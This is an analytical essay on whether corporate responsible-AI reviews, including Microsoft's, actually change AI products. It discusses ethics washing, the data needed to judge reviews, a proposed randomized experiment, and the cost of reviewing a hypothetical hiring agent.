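In tests, the speech-capable Phi-4 model inferred sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's country of origin, in 27 per cent of prompts. Adding an instruction not to do so cut this to 0.4 per cent. However, Microsoft released the model openly, so other developers can leave the instruction out.

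Microsoft says it tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safeguards, then switched on the filters, examined what still got through, and added more detectors. This is good evidence that testing changes products, but weaker evidence that the central review does, because the product team did much of this work itself.

Some changes came from what customers wanted rather than from a review. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, wanted to control its web searches separately from other features, and Microsoft added a setting for this in November 2024. Customers can take their business elsewhere if they don't get a change they ask for. Job applicants have no such influence over the vendor of a hiring agent, so they depend more on reviewers to raise their concerns.

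Microsoft chose the few cases it described, so they don't show how often its reviews change products. It probably has some of the missing data, since in September 2024 it introduced an internal dashboard that tracks whether teams have completed their responsible AI requirements.

Publishing a refusal rate might pressure reviewers to refuse a certain number of products and might lead teams to avoid submitting doubtful ones. Publishing the number of products that changed, with a few categories of change, would carry less of that risk and tell outsiders more.

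Microsoft also cites a survey by the market research firm IDC. Among respondents who used responsible AI tools to manage risk, more than 75 per cent said the tools had helped with things like data privacy, customer experience and brand reputation. The survey carries Microsoft's name, and Microsoft sells such tools. Most of the listed benefits also go to the company using them, and a respondent could truthfully report a better reputation even if the tools had never changed a product.

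### Are the reviews for show?

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses its reviews to look responsible while releasing what it would have released anyway. Some practitioners share this worry. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Practitioners in other studies feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking because they had so little time.

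The US scholar Lauren Edelman found that employers responded to ambiguous discrimination laws by setting up procedures and human resources offices. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith, even when the employer's practices had stayed the same. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance. If someone sued over the hiring agent, a file of completed reviews could help the company in the same way, whether or not the agent had become fairer. California's civil rights rules offer some protection against this because they also treat the employer's response to its test results as relevant.

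One reply to the critics is that good advice often doesn't appear in review statistics. Suppose a reviewer tells the hiring agent's developers in the first week that it should not open personnel records, and they design it without that access. The final review then approves the agent with no changes, so no refusal or correction is recorded. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team gives this kind of guidance on new technologies before the company has a formal policy on them.

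Reviewers' early advice may change a design before the release decision, so a low refusal rate doesn't show whether reviews affect what gets released. But a company can't expect outsiders to take the influence of that advice on trust. It needs to keep the first design and the reviewer's comments so that somebody can later see what changed.

Another reply is that formal duties give companies the staff and knowledge to do better, even if the first reviews are poor. Deng and colleagues found some support for this. In early studies, practitioners who didn't think of fairness as part of their job still worried about privacy, because privacy laws had made their companies pay attention to it. Even the prospect of a law can lead a company to create positions and set aside money.

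To prepare for the first bans under the EU AI Act, which applied from February 2025, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions about systems already on the market, and experts followed up on the answers. It also restricted more uses and changed its customer contracts. The questions remain in the internal review tool, so teams that build new systems have to answer them too. Microsoft doesn't say how many existing systems it had to change.

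New staff and procedures don't guarantee results. Deng and colleagues note that boards for reviewing algorithms are still rare and often lack clear authority. Student investigators found few audits published under New York's law on hiring tools. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules may also have made it harder for responsible AI teams to argue for immediate funding.

The charge of ethics washing is most convincing when reviewers see a finished product and cannot block its release. It is less convincing when they can block a team's funding or access to data, because the team then has to deal with their objections. A company that wants to answer the charge should therefore start by publishing who can stop a release and how often they have done so.

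### What data would settle the question?

For each agent, a company could record the design submitted for review, every requirement the reviewers set, what the team did in response, and whether the agent was released, restricted, refused or withdrawn. Outside researchers could then separate changes in wording from changes in substance, as Nishi and colleagues did.

Critics who think the reviews are mostly for show expect them to change mainly documents, with teams rarely meeting requirements that cost money or delay a launch. Defenders who think early advice works expect many agents to lose a tool, a data source or a purpose between intake and the formal review, even though reviewers refuse few of them at the end.

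These records would still not prove that the review caused a change, because developers improve their products for other reasons too. The company could find out with an experiment that randomly assigns half of its medium-risk agents to a review at the design stage and the other half to the usual review before launch. Just before release, testers who didn't know which agents were in which group would count the agents with a serious fault. Every agent would still be reviewed, so the experiment would put nobody at extra risk.

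It would need a lot of agents. Suppose 20 per cent of agents with a late review have a serious fault and an early review cuts this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the company would need this many agents in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

Microsoft reviews enough products to run such an experiment within a year, even if only a fifth of them qualified. The company with the hiring agent couldn't do it alone, but several companies could pool their results.

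A company that uses a risk score for triage could also compare agents that scored just high enough for a full review with those that scored just too low. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in later complaints or faults would probably be due to the review. The comparison fails if teams adjust their answers to stay below the limit. A single point can decide the risk level, as it did in Canada's hiring pilot, so researchers would first have to check whether suspiciously many agents score just below the limit.

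### Costs and delay

Few studies measure how much time and effort reviews take. The Stanford researchers were willing to repeat the process, which suggests that it wasn't too demanding, and they asked for more guidance on how to think through the issues. The studies of companies that Deng and colleagues reviewed contain many complaints about delay, but these complaints don't show how long the reviews took or how much of that time was avoidable. The studies also describe exhausted reviewers who took on work beyond their own jobs, a burden that wouldn't appear in a project's budget.

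The hiring agent saves recruiters at most 17 hours a month, so as a rough estimate, a five-week review would postpone about 19 hours of saved time. That is a small loss if the review closes a gap that would keep about 29 qualified people in Group B from getting an interview each year.

The reviewers' time is a bigger burden. If five people each spend a 40-hour week on the reviews and tests, they use 200 hours, as much as the agent can save in a year. The company could spread some of this work by using the agent for other types of job, but it would have to test for bias in each of them. Small companies have a harder time, because reviewing one agent takes them about as much work as it takes a large company with its own team of specialists.

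The estimate would be useful before coding starts. The head of recruitment might decide that an agent that copies qualifications into a table, without scoring anyone, is better value because it needs much less testing. The company would then never build the riskier agent, so it wouldn't appear in any count of refused releases.
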